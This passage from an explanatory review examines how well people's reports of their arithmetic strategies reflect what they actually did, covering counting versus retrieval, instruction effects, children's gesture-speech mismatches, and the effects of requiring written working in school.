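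Both papers describe an experiment by Fayol and Thevenot in which people solved additions and subtractions faster if the plus or minus sign appeared 150 milliseconds before the numbers. An early sign did not help with multiplications or doubles. People can't look up the answer to a sum before seeing the numbers, but they could get ready to count.

### The case for retrieval

Psychologists who think adults remember these answers have their own explanations of why larger sums take longer. In Siegler's model, each problem is linked to several possible answers with different strengths. For 2 + 1, the answer 3 has 80% of the total strength, so the model retrieves it on 80% of attempts. For 3 + 5, the strength is spread more evenly over several answers. If the retrieved answer's strength is below a confidence threshold, the model chooses a strategy again and may try memory again. Harder sums can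 therefore take longer without any counting.

Other theorists point to practice and interference. Hamann and Ashcraft found that sums with larger numbers appear less often in elementary school textbooks, which could make the answers harder to recall. Zbrodoff and Logan think that similar facts interfere with each other.

Uittenhove and colleagues reply that none of this explains the steep increase in response times on the easiest and most practised sums. They also doubt that practice could have such a large effect. When people decide whether a string of letters is a word, a roughly fiftyfold difference in how common the word is changes their response times by only about 15 milliseconds. Response times for 2 + 1 and 2 + 4 differed by more than 90 milliseconds, even though adults have met both sums many times.

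Groen and Parkman had suggested another explanation in 1972, which raises the averaging problem again. They found that adults' times also rose with the smaller number, by about 20 milliseconds per unit. They proposed that adults usually remember the answer but fall back on counting about 5% of the time. If adults count at 410 milliseconds per step, as their first graders did, then counting on 5% of trials adds 0.05 × 410, or about 20 milliseconds per step, to the average.

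Uittenhove and colleagues argue that people who sometimes fell back on slow counting would also do so on sums like 6 + 3, where times did not rise with the total. This is reasonable, but their experiment does not completely rule out the averaging problem, because the students reported a strategy only once for each sum, a week after the timed trials. Someone who remembered the answer to 3 + 2 then might have counted on one of the six timed trials. Counting at 400 milliseconds per step on 12% of trials would be enough to produce an increase of about 47 milliseconds. A defender of retrieval would still have to explain why people lapse into counting on 3 + 2 but not on 6 + 3.

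The counting account has weaknesses too. If people took one equal step per unit, each unit should add about the same time. But when the first number was 1, each extra unit in the second number added only 17 milliseconds, compared with 53 to 60 when the first number was 2, 3 or 4. The evidence also comes from very few sums. Without those that include a 1, only six remain (2 + 3, 2 + 4, 3 + 4 and their reversals), though times on these still rose by 34 milliseconds per unit.

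The supposed limit of four would be more convincing if the theory had clearly predicted it. Uittenhove and colleagues had said beforehand that fast counting might extend to larger numbers, or might stop at four because of limits on attention, so either result would have fit some version of their account.

The dispute is mostly about very small sums, and the broader distinction between remembering an answer and working it out has stronger support. *Elementary Subtraction* reports four experiments on basic subtraction facts. Solution times and errors rose sharply when the starting number was 11 or more, and so did people's reports that they had not simply remembered the answer. On these larger problems, people also made more mistakes on a second task done at the same time, as one would expect if they were working out the answers. The paper supports Siegler's model but calls it "a serious challenge"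 to tell the possible solution processes apart.

Psychologists have not settled the matter. Chen and Campbell disputed the counting account in 2018, and Thevenot and Barrouillet defended it in 2020.

### Whether children count automatically too

Most of this evidence comes from adults. *Ten-year-old children strategies in mental addition* (Thevenot, Barrouillet and colleagues, 2016) extends the counting account to ten-year-olds. For more than thirty years, psychologists had assumed that children of this age mainly remember sums up to 10. If adults still count to solve very small sums, children may not switch to memory at around age ten, so another project, *Suivi d'enfants dans une tâche de résolution d'additions sur 3 années*, followed children's addition over three years.

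In 2007, Thevenot, Fanget and Fayol devised a method that doesn't depend on reports or solution times, and *Retrieval from Memory or Procedural Strategies for Addition Problems* (2011) applied it to ten-year-olds. After people solve a sum, the experimenter tests whether they still recognize the numbers in it. A long calculation should weaken their memory of those numbers, while retrieving the answer should leave it mostly intact. Metcalfe (2010) describes the complaint that strategy reports are more like opinions than objective measures, and says only that the method "ostensibly" solved the problem. Even if the method works as intended, it is poorly suited to detecting automatic counting, because a count that takes a fraction of a second leaves little time for people to forget the numbers.

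Brain recordings have the same problem if researchers label the trials using the children's own reports. In *Oscillatory electroencephalographic patterns of arithmetic problem solving in fourth graders*, children choose between "retrieve", "procedure" and "unknown" after each answer. If some "retrieve" trials were really fast counts, the recordings for retrieval would include counting. Uittenhove and colleagues add that activity in memory regions wouldn't prove retrieval, because counting also requires recalling the order of the numbers.

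Automatic counting is probably a bigger problem for reports from older children than for those from the second and third graders Wu and colleagues studied, who were eight on average. Uittenhove and colleagues argue that automatic counting requires turning digits into quantities without effort, which children do not seem to do before nine or ten. Younger children also count much more slowly, at 400 milliseconds or more per number, which gives them time to notice each step. An eight-year-old who counts silently and then says "I remembered" could therefore probably have given an accurate report.

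## How the questioner's instructions change strategy reports

A child who counted silently, and could report it accurately, may still say "I remembered" if the teacher seems to want that answer. Grading makes the teacher's preference obvious. If a worksheet gives marks for splitting 8 + 5 into 8 + 2 + 3, a child who remembered 13 has a reason to write out the split anyway. In the experiments closest to this situation, psychologists deliberately hinted to adults which strategy they wanted to hear about.

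### Hinting at the wanted strategy

Until the 1990s, the leading models of adult arithmetic assumed that people remember the answers to single-digit problems. LeFevre and colleagues challenged this in 1996 with the addition study described in the last section and a similar study of multiplication. Many adults reported using procedures, meaning any method other than remembering the answer, such as counting on or working out 6 × 7 from 6 × 6. In the addition study, they did so on 29% of trials. If the reports were accurate, the models were wrong about a large minority of answers.

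In *Telling stories*, Kirk and Ashcraft (2001) repeated LeFevre's studies, again with adults, but changed the instructions. They gave some participants instructions that favoured remembering and others instructions that favoured procedures, and compared both with control groups. Participants' reports shifted toward the strategy that their instructions favoured.

This matters even when experimenters don't intend to bias anyone. Metcalfe (2010), in *Strategy Use and Basic Arithmetic Cognition in Adults*, lists six studies in which adults reported using procedures on 21% to 34% of simple additions. The studies tested different people, but differences in the wording of the instructions could also explain some of the spread. *Individual strategy ratings improve the control for task difficulty effects in arithmetic* also cites such differences as a reason to be cautious when comparing these percentages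 across studies.

It's also hard to say what a neutral instruction would be. In one of Metcalfe's own experiments, students chose after every problem from a menu of "Transform, Count, Remember, Other", and they kept a sheet defining each option. Adults can infer from the menu that counting is an acceptable way to add. This might help some people admit that they count when they would otherwise be too embarrassed, but others might pick "Count" now and then because it seems odd to give the same answer every time. A researcher who knew only that the menu increased reports of counting could not tell whether it made the reports more or less accurate.

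### Reading reports and times together

A hint can change how people solve a problem, how they say they solved it, or both. Solution times can help distinguish these cases, because using a procedure usually takes longer than retrieving the answer from memory.

Suppose that an adult takes 0.8 seconds to remember an answer and 1.6 seconds to calculate one. With no hint, the adult calculates on 25% of trials and reports this accurately. The experimenter then hints that calculation is interesting, and the adult reports calculating on 50% of trials. These numbers are invented, but they show what to look for:

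| | Trials reported as calculated | Average time, all trials | Average time, "calculated" trials | Average time, "remembered" trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No hint | 25% | 1.0 s | 1.6 s | 0.8 s |
| Hint changes the strategy | 50% | 1.2 s | 1.6 s | 0.8 s |
| Hint changes only the account | 50% | 1.0 s | 1.2 s | 0.8 s |

If the adult actually calculates more often, the overall average time rises. If the adult only reports calculating more often, the average stays at 1.0 seconds, and the trials reported as calculated look suspiciously fast because half of them were remembered. If a hint favoured remembering and changed only the reports, slow calculations would turn up among the "remembered" trials.

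If people's reports change but their response times don't, the simplest explanation is that they are only describing their strategy differently. If both change in the way the table predicts, the strategy probably changed too, but a hint can also slow people down by making them more careful. Someone who remembers 13 and checks it before speaking will take longer, even though they found the answer the same way.

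The distribution of solution times can help show how a hint affects people. Metcalfe separates the main body of the distribution from its long upper tail, and associates retrieval mainly with the body and procedures mainly with the tail. If a hint makes people calculate on a few extra trials, the tail should grow while most trials stay as fast as before. If it makes people cautious about everything, the whole distribution should shift toward longer times.

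Response times can also differ between people who use the same strategies and report them accurately. Núñez-Peña, Colomé and Tubau, in *Efficiency of Arithmetic Procedures Modulates the Problem-Size Effect in Subtraction*, compared people with stronger and weaker arithmetic skills. The two groups reported the same mixture of strategies for subtractions of each size and were equally fast on trials where they reported remembering the answer. The stronger group did better when using procedures. A researcher who expected equal reports to mean equal times might have wrongly concluded that one group had misreported its strategies.

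### Number words in place of digits

Psychologists have also changed strategy reports without giving any hint, by writing the sum in words. Adults report procedures more often when they see "four + eight" than when they see "4 + 8". These experiments are good practice in reading the two kinds of evidence, because the experimenter expresses no preference that participants could try to satisfy.

Metcalfe suspected that people calculate more when sums are written in words because those sums look unfamiliar. Sixty students practised sums written in words, using only four of the eight numbers from 2 to 9, and then solved sums they had not practised. They reported remembering the answer more often when a new sum combined numbers from the practice session. In a second experiment, the students practised saying which of two written numbers was larger instead of adding, and they again reported remembering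 more often when a sum combined practised numbers. Times and errors changed in line with the reports in both experiments.

We would expect this pattern if people had changed strategy. Practice would also help people read the words faster, so the times alone would be weak evidence. But faster reading would not by itself make people report remembering more of the answers, and nobody had told them that the practised numbers should be easier to remember.

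In *Mental Arithmetic Processes*, Frampton and Faulkenberry showed completed sums such as "3 + 7 = 10", in digits or in words, to 23 Texan undergraduates and asked whether each sum was true. After each answer, the student picked one of five descriptions of how they had decided. The students most often said that the sum had looked right or wrong, but for larger sums written in words they shifted towards saying they had calculated the answer and compared it with the one shown.

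If they had really started calculating on those sums, words should have slowed them down more on large sums than on small ones, but words added about half a second overall and almost the same amount for both sizes. An earlier Canadian experiment with the same design had found the shift in both reports and times.

By the simple rule, only the students' accounts changed in Texas. They may have felt that a long, awkward line such as "eight + nine = seventeen" must have taken some calculation. But if calculating was not much slower than judging whether a sum looked right, a real change of strategy would barely show in the times. Frampton and Faulkenberry think their sample was large enough, because the estimated difference was so close to zero. With 23 people, though, that estimate has a wide margin of error, so a modest slowdown could have gone undetected.

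A measure that didn't depend on what people say would be a great help. Metcalfe tested one such measure, described in the last section, in which people try to recognize the numbers in a sum they have just solved, and found two problems with it.

People were 390 milliseconds slower to recognize a number after a large addition than after a task in which they only compared numbers. But they were also 162 milliseconds slower to say whether an unrelated number was odd or even, which requires no memory of the sum. About 40% of the delay could therefore come from the effort of switching to a new task after a hard one.

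The method also missed a difference that it should have detected. In an experiment with 48 students, those doing additions reported using procedures on 23% of trials and those doing multiplications on 9%, yet recognition was no slower after addition. The reports could have been wrong, but studies of brain activity and brain injury also suggest that people rely on procedures more for addition. Metcalfe concludes that the method can't reliably replace asking people.

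### Adults who can remember but prefer to calculate

Adults have some choice about how to solve 7 + 6, and a hint in the instructions may affect that choice. Kirk and Ashcraft's result is often taken as a reason to distrust strategy reports, but it would be a strong reason only if the instructions had changed what people reported without changing how they did the arithmetic.

*Group differences in adult simple arithmetic* compares how adults do arithmetic when they can choose a strategy and when they can't. One group, called perfectionists, correctly remembered far more answers when they had no choice than when they could use any method. They knew the answers but often preferred to work them out. Another group, the "not-so-good retrievers", remembered fewer correct answers than the others in both conditions.

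In Siegler's model, a perfectionist would be someone with a high confidence threshold, who often rejects a remembered answer and calculates instead. An instruction that favours remembering could lower that threshold, so the person accepts an answer they would normally have checked by counting. Their report of remembering would then be accurate, but the instruction would have changed how they solved the problem.

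A not-so-good retriever is less able to comply in this way, because they may not remember an answer to 8 + 9 strongly enough to use it. If the experimenter clearly wants to hear "I remembered", this person can say they didn't, guess, or calculate the answer and then claim to have remembered it. The same hint could therefore lead one participant to change strategy and another to change only their report. Averaged over both participants, reports would shift a lot, but solution times would shift less than the reports imply.

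The evidence that Kirk and Ashcraft's instructions changed adults' reports is stronger than the evidence that they made the reports less accurate. The instructions may instead have changed how the adults solved the problems. Either way, the reports are a poor guide to how often adults normally calculate. The difference would matter to a teacher, because a child who has started to split numbers has learned something that a child who only writes the split has not.

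### Asking without hinting

Asking people to report their strategies might change how they work, even if the questioner has no preference between strategies. *Doing as they are told and telling it like it is* (Smith-Chant and LeFevre, 2003) tested this with 64 adults, who solved single-digit multiplication problems under instructions that stressed speed and under instructions that stressed accuracy. Half also described how they had solved the problems, and the other half only gave answers.

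Having to describe their methods did not affect the performance of adults with average or high arithmetic fluency, but it made adults with low fluency slower and more accurate. The low-fluency adults were also more sensitive than the others to the demand for speed or accuracy, but only when they had to describe their methods.

Adults with low fluency were no more responsive to the instructions than anyone else when they worked without giving reports. When they had to explain themselves, they seem to have paid closer attention to what the experimenter wanted in other respects too. They may have felt judged on arithmetic they thought they ought to know, though the experiment did not test that explanation.

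It's less clear whether they changed strategy. Someone who can't quite remember 7 × 8 could calculate it from 7 × 7, which would be slower and probably more reliable than guessing, or could recall 56 and spend another second checking it. We can't tell which happened by comparing reports with times, as is usually done, because the people in the other group gave no reports. The groups were also small. If Smith-Chant and LeFevre divided the participants evenly into three levels of fluency, only about eleven of the low-fluency adults gave reports.

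The effect could still mislead researchers who compare skilled and unskilled people. If reporting slows only the less fluent group, the gap between the groups will look wider than it is when nobody asks for reports. *Individual strategy ratings improve the control for task difficulty effects in arithmetic* raises this concern about its own method, which worked well with participants of average or above-average IQ.

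### Why children were less affected

Robinson ran a similar test with children in grades 1, 3 and 5 in *The Validity of Verbal Reports in Children's Subtraction* (2001). Some children gave no report, some reported after solving each problem, and others reported while solving it. The reports were accurate, and asking for them had few effects on performance.

This is reassuring about ordinary questioning, and it fits the last section's finding that what children said closely matched what adults observed. Some of the children gave no report, so Robinson could also test for reactivity, which the agreement studies did not do.

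Robinson's result is hard to reconcile with Smith-Chant and LeFevre's if low skill makes people sensitive to being asked. First graders are less fluent than almost any adult, so they should have shown the largest effects. One possible explanation is that adults with low fluency often have two usable methods, unreliable recall and slower calculation, and a little pressure is enough to make them switch from one to the other. A first grader who has memorized few subtractions will count whether or not anyone asks. Adults may also be more embarrassed about having to work out 7 × 8 than six-year-olds are about counting on their fingers.

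Skill could still affect the quality of the reports. In *Evaluating the Consistency of Verbal Reports and the Use of Cognitive Models*, Wang (2011) had 71 Grade 12 students talk through 15 multiple-choice questions from a mathematics examination, both while solving them and afterwards. Higher-achieving students gave more consistent accounts than moderate achievers. Consistent accounts can be inaccurate, since a student can tell the same wrong story twice, but when two accounts differ, at least one must have left something out or added something.

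How children report their strategies may also matter. In *First- and second-order reactivity to verbal protocols*, 99 fourteen-year-olds answered six questions, and more questions a week later. Fifty-eight wrote down their answers and explanations, while 41 explained aloud during and after solving. The two groups showed different mixtures of strategies in the first session, and their choices also changed differently between sessions. The paper calls an effect on the current problem first-order reactivity and an effect on later problems second-order reactivity.

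This conflicts with Robinson's result less than it seems. The experiment compared writing with talking but had no group that did neither, so it can't show which of the two changed what the students did. Some of the difference may also be in what the students reported rather than what they did, because a student who is writing can leave out a false start that a student who is talking has already said aloud. The possibility of second-order effects is still worth taking seriously in schools, where teachers ask for written working on hundreds of problems rather than six.

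The most important difference between Robinson's study and Kirk and Ashcraft's seems to be the strength of the hint. Robinson varied whether and when children had to report, without steering them towards a particular strategy, whereas Kirk and Ashcraft did try to steer people. A child can normally answer "How did you get that?" honestly without losing marks, but if the marks are for one method, an honest child who used another loses them. Kirk and Ashcraft's hints carried no such penalty, so a grade, or a reward for a model's reasoning text, could well have a stronger effect than they found.

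Age could also matter, in either direction. Young children may be keener to please an adult, but an observer is also more likely to see them counting and notice if they report a different strategy.

To separate these explanations, an experimenter could add a hint to Robinson's design. Some children would hear that good mathematicians remember their subtraction facts, others that good mathematicians work them out, and the rest would hear neither. Half of each group would report their strategies, and half would only give answers. The children who only gave answers would have no report to adjust, so if their solution times and finger counting changed with the hint, the hint must have changed how they did the arithmetic. If the hint changed the reported strategies but not the solution times or finger counting in either half, it had only taught children what to say.

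## Children whose gestures and words describe different strategies

When children explain how they solved a problem, their gestures sometimes indicate one strategy while their words describe another. Psychologists call this a gesture-speech mismatch. They have often studied it with problems such as 3 + 4 + 5 = __ + 5, which test mathematical equivalence, the idea that both sides of an equation represent the same quantity.

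The right answer is 7, but most American fourth graders don't yet firmly grasp the idea. *Knowledge Conveyed in Gesture Is Not Tied to the Hands* (Garber, Alibali and Goldin-Meadow, 1998) lists the six strategies that nine- and ten-year-olds most often describe, the first three of which are wrong.

| Strategy | What the child does | Typical gesture | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add all | Adds 3, 4, 5 and 5 | Points at all four numbers | 17 |
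| Add to equal sign | Adds 3, 4 and 5 | Points at the three numbers on the left | 12 |
| Carry | Copies the 3 into the blank | Points at the 3, then at the blank | 3 |
| Equalize | Finds the number that makes both sides 12 | Sweeps a hand across each side | 7 |
| Grouping | Adds 3 and 4, the numbers that appear only on the left | Makes a grabbing motion below the 3 and 4 | 7 |
| Add-subtract | Adds the left side, then subtracts the 5 on the right | Points at the numbers on the left, then pulls a hand down under the 5 on the right | 7 |

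Every strategy for 8 + 5 gives 13. Here each wrong strategy gives a different answer, so the answer is evidence of what the child did.

### Hands that pick out the right numbers

*Gesture's Role in Speaking, Learning, and Creating Language* (Goldin-Meadow and Alibali, 2013) describes a boy who put 18 in the blank of 5 + 6 + 7 = __ + 7. He said he had added the numbers on the left, which come to 18. But he pointed only to the 5 and the 6, which add up to the right answer, 11.

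In *Assessing Knowledge Conveyed in Gesture*, Alibali, Flevares and Goldin-Meadow (1997) showed 20 teachers and 20 undergraduates videotaped explanations by 12 children, including the boy. One teacher said that the boy hadn't connected the two 7s, and that once he did, it should be fairly clear that the 5 and 6 belonged in the box. The teachers were more likely to mention a strategy that a child had shown only in gesture than one the child had not shown at all.

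The boy's gesture could also mean less than it seems to. He may have started pointing along the left side and stopped before he reached the 7. To keep a child's words from influencing how coders read the gestures, Garber and colleagues had one coder listen to the explanations with the picture off and another watch them with the sound off. When a further coder checked a sample, the coders agreed on 98% of the spoken explanations and 86% of the gestured ones.

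The coders' lower agreement on gesture matters because misreading a gesture usually turns a match into a mismatch. If each coder was wrong in half of the disagreements, they would record about 0.4 mismatches on average for a child whose six explanations all matched. Children who showed some strategies only in gesture averaged three mismatches in six explanations, which is too many for coding errors to explain. But a single mismatch could be a coding error, so it is weak evidence that a child's gestures and words described different strategies.

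### Mismatches and later learning

In 1988, Perry, Church and Goldin-Meadow reported that children who produced many mismatches were more likely to benefit from a lesson than children who produced few. *Transitions in Concept Acquisition* (Goldin-Meadow, Alibali and Church, 1993) describes the study. The children solved six equivalence problems and explained their answers. None of them got any right, and each child produced between zero and six mismatches.

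Every child started with a score of zero, so the children with many mismatches can't have done better just by starting ahead. Perry and colleagues also used a statistical model to predict scores after the lesson from age, grade, mathematical level and mismatches. Removing mismatches made the model significantly worse, but removing any one of the other three factors did not.

Mismatching also doesn't seem to be a general habit of speech. Children who mismatched on equivalence tended not to do so when they explained conservation, which they had already mastered. Conservation is the idea that pouring water into a different container or spreading out a row of checkers doesn't change the quantity.

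The study has a weakness: the group with few mismatches included children who hardly gestured. A child who doesn't gesture can't produce a mismatch, so part of the difference between the groups may come from how much the children gestured.

In 1999, Church used conservation problems to test whether mismatches are just a sign of knowing several strategies, which a researcher could learn by listening. The number of mismatches, the number of answers with two spoken strategies and the total number of spoken strategies each predicted learning, but when Church put all three into one model, only the number of mismatches predicted it.

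In a 1993 study of 58 fourth graders, Alibali and Goldin-Meadow counted the strategies that children expressed only in gesture. They classed 35 of the children as mismatching before instruction and 23 as matching. The mismatching children showed an average of 1.77 strategies in gesture that they never put into words, compared with 0.52 for the matching children. The two groups did not differ reliably in how many strategies they expressed in both gesture and words.

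Alibali and Goldin-Meadow then followed the children through the lesson. The typical path began with one wrong strategy in both words and gestures, went through a period of mismatches, and ended with one correct strategy in both. Most of the children who gestured followed all or part of this path. This standard is generous, since it would include a child who began to mismatch but never reached a correct strategy. Church had found in a study of conservation that many children who mismatched went back to a single wrong idea if they weren't taught.

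### Telling children to gesture

Children whose gestures and words mismatch might learn more for some reason unrelated to gesturing. Broaders, Cook and colleagues therefore tested what happens when children are told to gesture (*Making children gesture brings out implicit knowledge and leads to learning*, 2007). In the first experiment, 106 children explained their answers to six problems with no instructions about their hands. For the next six problems, the experimenters told some children to move their hands and others to keep them still, and gave the rest no instruction (CogBlog, *Good News for Individuals Who Gesture!*, 2013).

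Children who had to gesture often added correct strategies that they had not expressed before, but they expressed these only in gesture and still got the problems wrong. *Gesturing unlocks children's maths skills* (Jarrett, 2007) gives the example of a child sweeping a palm under the left side of the problem and then under the right, as if to show that the two sides should be equal.

In the second experiment, 70 children had to either gesture or keep their hands still while explaining, and then had a lesson. On a final test of six problems, those who had gestured solved an average of 1.5 more than those who had kept still. Goldin-Meadow and Alibali add that the children who had expressed new strategies in gesture were particularly likely to learn.

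An instruction about how to explain an answer affected what children learned later, even though it did not correct their answers at the time. This is a form of reactivity that is useful to a teacher. But the gap of 1.5 problems is between children who moved their hands and children who had to keep them still, and keeping still may have done some harm. In other experiments that Goldin-Meadow and Alibali review, people who gestured while explaining their solutions remembered more of an unrelated list than people who didn't, even when the experimenter decided who gestured.

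Broaders and colleagues think that gesturing brought out knowledge the children already had, but it could also have helped them discover something new. A child who has to move their hands might sweep a palm under each side of the equation because no other gesture comes to mind, and only then notice that the sides are alike. Gesturing could prepare the child for a lesson either way, but it would reveal what the child had been thinking while solving the problem only if the child already had the knowledge.

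### Strategies that children consider but don't use

When a child counts on their fingers but claims to have just known the answer, researchers usually conclude that the child counted. By contrast, Alibali, McNeil and Perrott (1998) suggest in *What Makes Children Change Their Minds?* that a strategy seen only in gesture is one the child considered but didn't use to get the answer. If they are right, the boy who wrote 18 accurately described how he got it, and his gestures showed that he had also noticed the option of grouping the 5 and the 6.

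His answer supports his words, because grouping would have given 11. The same is true of the children in Broaders's experiments who gestured a correct strategy but wrote a wrong number. They expressed the strategy in gesture before they put it into words, much as the second graders used the inversion shortcut before reporting it. But the second graders' fast answers showed that they were using the shortcut.

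When a child's words and gestures describe different strategies, the written answer can sometimes show which one the child used. Suppose a child looks at 5 + 3 + 4 = __ + 4 and says "I added 5 plus 3 plus 4" while pointing at all four numbers. If the child wrote 12, the words describe the strategy used. If the child wrote 16, the gestures describe it and the words don't. Researchers could sort mismatches by answer to find out how often the words describe the strategy used and how often the gestures do. This doesn't work when the words and gestures show two different correct strategies, because a correct answer fits both.

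Goldin-Meadow and colleagues argue that both strategies are active while the child is solving the problem, which is a stronger claim than that the child knows both. To test this, they had children solve equivalence problems while trying to remember a list of words. Mismatching and matching children both got almost none of the problems right, but the mismatching children remembered fewer words, so they seem to have been working harder on the problems.

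This is evidence against the idea that children think up the second strategy only when someone asks for an explanation. They may still not have used that strategy, since considering and rejecting it would also take effort.

Garber and colleagues asked children to rate possible answers, a task that didn't involve gesture. After explaining their own solutions, the children saw answers from each of the six strategies and called each one right, maybe right, maybe wrong or wrong. The researchers scored these ratings from 4 down to 1. For two of the three correct strategies, the experimenter wrote an intermediate step such as 3 + 4 in the blank, because the final answer would have been 7 for all three.

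The main comparison involved 17 children who had shown some strategies only in gesture:

| How the child had expressed the strategy | Average rating, all strategies (17 children) | Average rating, wrong strategies only (8 children) |
|---|---|---|
| In words | 2.99 | 3.17 |
| Only in gesture | 2.05 | 2.31 |
| Not at all | 1.55 | 1.17 |

The children rated strategies they had expressed in gesture above strategies they had not expressed, so the coders had picked up something the children knew. The second column shows that the children did not simply prefer correct answers. Garber and colleagues conclude that knowledge in gesture is "not tied to the hands".

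The ratings also fit the view of Alibali, McNeil and Perrott. A score of 2.05 is close to "maybe wrong", which would be an odd rating for a strategy the child had just used, while strategies that children put into words averaged "maybe right". But a child can use a strategy while doubting it, so the ratings are weaker evidence than the answers about which strategy the child used.

### What the child noticed in the problem

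Alibali, McNeil and Perrott think that gesture-only strategies come from features of the problem that children have noticed (psychologists say "encoded") but not yet worked into their solutions. Children who get equivalence problems wrong often fail to encode the position of the equal sign, and may put it in the wrong place when they try to reconstruct a problem.

Alibali, McNeil and Perrott wanted to see what happens when children notice the equal sign. They gave four practice problems to 51 fourth graders who had got every problem wrong on a first test. One group saw ordinary problems, another saw the equal sign in red, and a third saw the red sign and also heard, "Make sure you notice where the equal sign is in the problem." Nobody taught the children a strategy or told them whether their answers were right.

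On the next test, the third group produced slightly more mismatches than before, while the other two produced fewer. More children in the third group showed new strategies only in gesture, and more dropped strategies they had earlier put into words. The groups did not differ systematically in how many children described new strategies aloud. Almost all the new strategies were wrong, so the children had not simply worked out how to solve the problems.

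We would expect this result if children's gestures show what they have noticed before they use it. The experiment didn't measure encoding directly, though, a limitation noted in the paper. An adult's remark about where the equal sign is may also have encouraged children to point at more of the problem when explaining it. Four weeks later, the groups no longer differed reliably in how much their mismatches had changed.

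Goldin-Meadow and colleagues describe an older experiment that did test encoding separately. In 1976, Siegler asked children which side of a balance scale would go down. Many five-year-olds and eight-year-olds chose the side with more weight and ignored how far the weights were from the middle. Only the eight-year-olds moved their heads in a way that suggested they had noticed the distances, and the encoding test confirmed that they had. They were also more likely than the five-year-olds to learn a better rule from instruction.

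Here the head movements and the encoding test showed that the children had noticed something they weren't using in their answers. I think the same is true of most mismatches in which the gestured strategy would have given a different answer. The difference between having information and using it also matters for AI models, because a classifier may find information in a model's internal activity that played no part in the model's answer.

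### Replications and the size of the effect

Researchers have since found that mismatches predict learning in children solving balance problems and in adults studying stereoisomers, molecules that differ only in how their atoms are arranged in space. *Gestures can help children learn mathematics*, a 2024 review, still treats mismatches as a sign that a child is ready to learn. Goldin-Meadow or her former collaborators did much of this research, so large studies by other groups would be useful.

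The size of the effect is less certain than its direction, partly because it depends on who counts as a mismatching child. Alibali and Goldin-Meadow classified 35 of 58 fourth graders as mismatching. Garber and colleagues looked for children who expressed at least one of the six common strategies only in gesture, and found 18 among 55.

Recent studies have tested which kind of lesson suits which child. Kersey, Carrazza and colleagues (2024), in *Effects of gesture and action training on the retention of math equivalence*, had some children gesture during lessons and others move objects. Four weeks later, the gesture group solved significantly more problems. In a second study, children had both kinds of training, and which order worked better depended on how many strategies they had expressed in speech and gesture beforehand. *Learners' Spontaneous Gesture Before a Math Lesson Predicts the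 Efficacy of Seeing* (2024) links children's gestures before a lesson to whether they benefit more from watching gestures or making them.

Kersey and colleagues call for larger samples and for a second measure to check what mismatches indicate. Some children never gesture, and a teacher who marks only written work doesn't see the gestures of those who do.

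## What required written working changes in school arithmetic

A teacher who asks pupils to show their working may require them to write out every calculation, teach them a written method such as long division, or award marks for the steps. Teachers often do all three at once, although the effects could be quite different. Pupils who are only required to write something might calculate as before and add the lines afterwards, while pupils who learn long division gain a new method. Marks give pupils a reason to write the expected steps whether or not they used them.

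In England's national mathematics test for eleven-year-olds, written working can earn a pupil credit when the answer is wrong. Under the *2022 key stage 2 mathematics test mark schemes* (2022), a pupil who answered 672 ÷ 21 correctly got two marks, with or without working. A pupil with a wrong answer could still get one mark by using a formal division method with no more than one arithmetic error, but a pupil who made the same error in their head got no marks.

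### Comparing free choice with an imposed strategy

Pupils who write their working tend to get more answers right, but this doesn't show that writing helps them. *Example Arithmetic Materials*, from the research organisation NFER, tells teachers that pupils who set out their working are more likely to reach a correct answer. The advice accompanies results for 544 ÷ 8, which fewer than 1% of middle-achieving pupils solved without a written method, but hardly any of them tried to do it that way. NFER's *Do methods matter?* adds that 86% of middle achievers used short division, compared with less than half of lower achievers.

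If weaker pupils write less, written methods will look more effective than they are. Pupils may also save mental calculation for easy problems, which would make mental calculation look more effective than it is. Psychologists call these distortions selection effects.

Siegler and Lemaire introduced the choice/no-choice method in 1997 to separate a strategy's effect on accuracy from the effects of who chooses it and for which problems. Children first solve a set of problems however they like, then solve matched sets using one strategy the experimenter assigns for each set. Because every child uses every strategy on every type of problem, differences in accuracy between the assigned strategies can't come from those choices. Comparing these results with the free-choice set shows whether each child tends to pick the strategy that works best for them.

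In *Solving multiplication and division problems*, Fagginger Auer (2016) used this method with 162 Dutch sixth graders and problems such as 850 ÷ 25 and 308 ÷ 14. When the pupils could choose, they solved 29% of the problems without writing anything. They got 60% of those right and 66% of the rest. When the experimenter decided whether they wrote, they got 53% right in their heads and 66% right on paper, so the free-choice figures understated the difference by about half.

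Writing helped pupils below the national median in mathematics much more than those above it. When the strategy was imposed, pupils below the median solved 36% of problems correctly in their heads and 56% on paper, while those above it solved 68% and 74%. Writing took 52 seconds per problem, compared with 46 for mental calculation.

### When pupils who calculate mentally have to write

Most pupils write down at least some of their calculations anyway, so requiring written working mainly affects those who would otherwise write nothing. In *Individual differences in strategy use on division problems*, Hickendorff, Van Putten and colleagues (2010) tested such a requirement on 362 Dutch sixth graders in their own classrooms.

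Most Dutch schools teach division by repeated subtraction of large multiples. To solve 736 ÷ 32, a pupil might subtract 20 × 32 (640) and then 3 × 32 (96). Nothing is left, so the answer is 20 + 3 = 23. Hickendorff and colleagues gave the pupils nine division problems to solve with or without writing. The pupils then solved new versions of the four hardest and had to write their calculations in a box. The teacher warned them that an answer beside an empty box would count as wrong.

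When pupils could choose their method, about 18% mostly calculated mentally and 43% mostly wrote. The other 39% wrote on the hard problems and calculated the easier ones in their heads. This group included hardly any weak pupils. Boys were more likely than girls to rely on mental calculation.

The rule reduced unwritten answers to the four hard problems from 20% to 2%. Pupils who had solved a problem mentally did better on the matching problem when they had to write out their working. The improvement was enough to raise a 50% chance of a correct answer to 66%. Pupils who had already written their calculations did about as well as before, so practice on the first set probably doesn't explain the gain.

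Pupils who calculated mentally and only filled in the box afterwards would have had no reason to become more accurate, unless writing the lines helped them notice mistakes. At least some pupils must therefore have worked differently. They may have switched to a better method, or kept the same method but written down numbers they would otherwise have forgotten. Some may have tried harder after the teacher warned them about empty boxes.

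Interviews give some idea of how pupils worked when writing was optional. One to three hours after the test, Hickendorff and colleagues asked 89 pupils about answers they had given without writing. For most of these answers, pupils described a mental calculation, usually with the same large multiples that other pupils wrote down. But on one problem with a decimal answer, 27% of the answers were guesses or estimates. A pupil who had guessed would have needed a different approach if required to write down a calculation.

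Fagginger Auer's results also suggest that writing changes the method. Pupils used a standard procedure on 60% of problems when they had to write, compared with 26% when they had to calculate mentally. Simplifications, such as rounding a number and then correcting for it, were also less common on paper. The comparison isn't perfect, because the experimenters identified written methods from the page but mental ones from interviews. Some pupils may have used a standard procedure in their heads and described it loosely.

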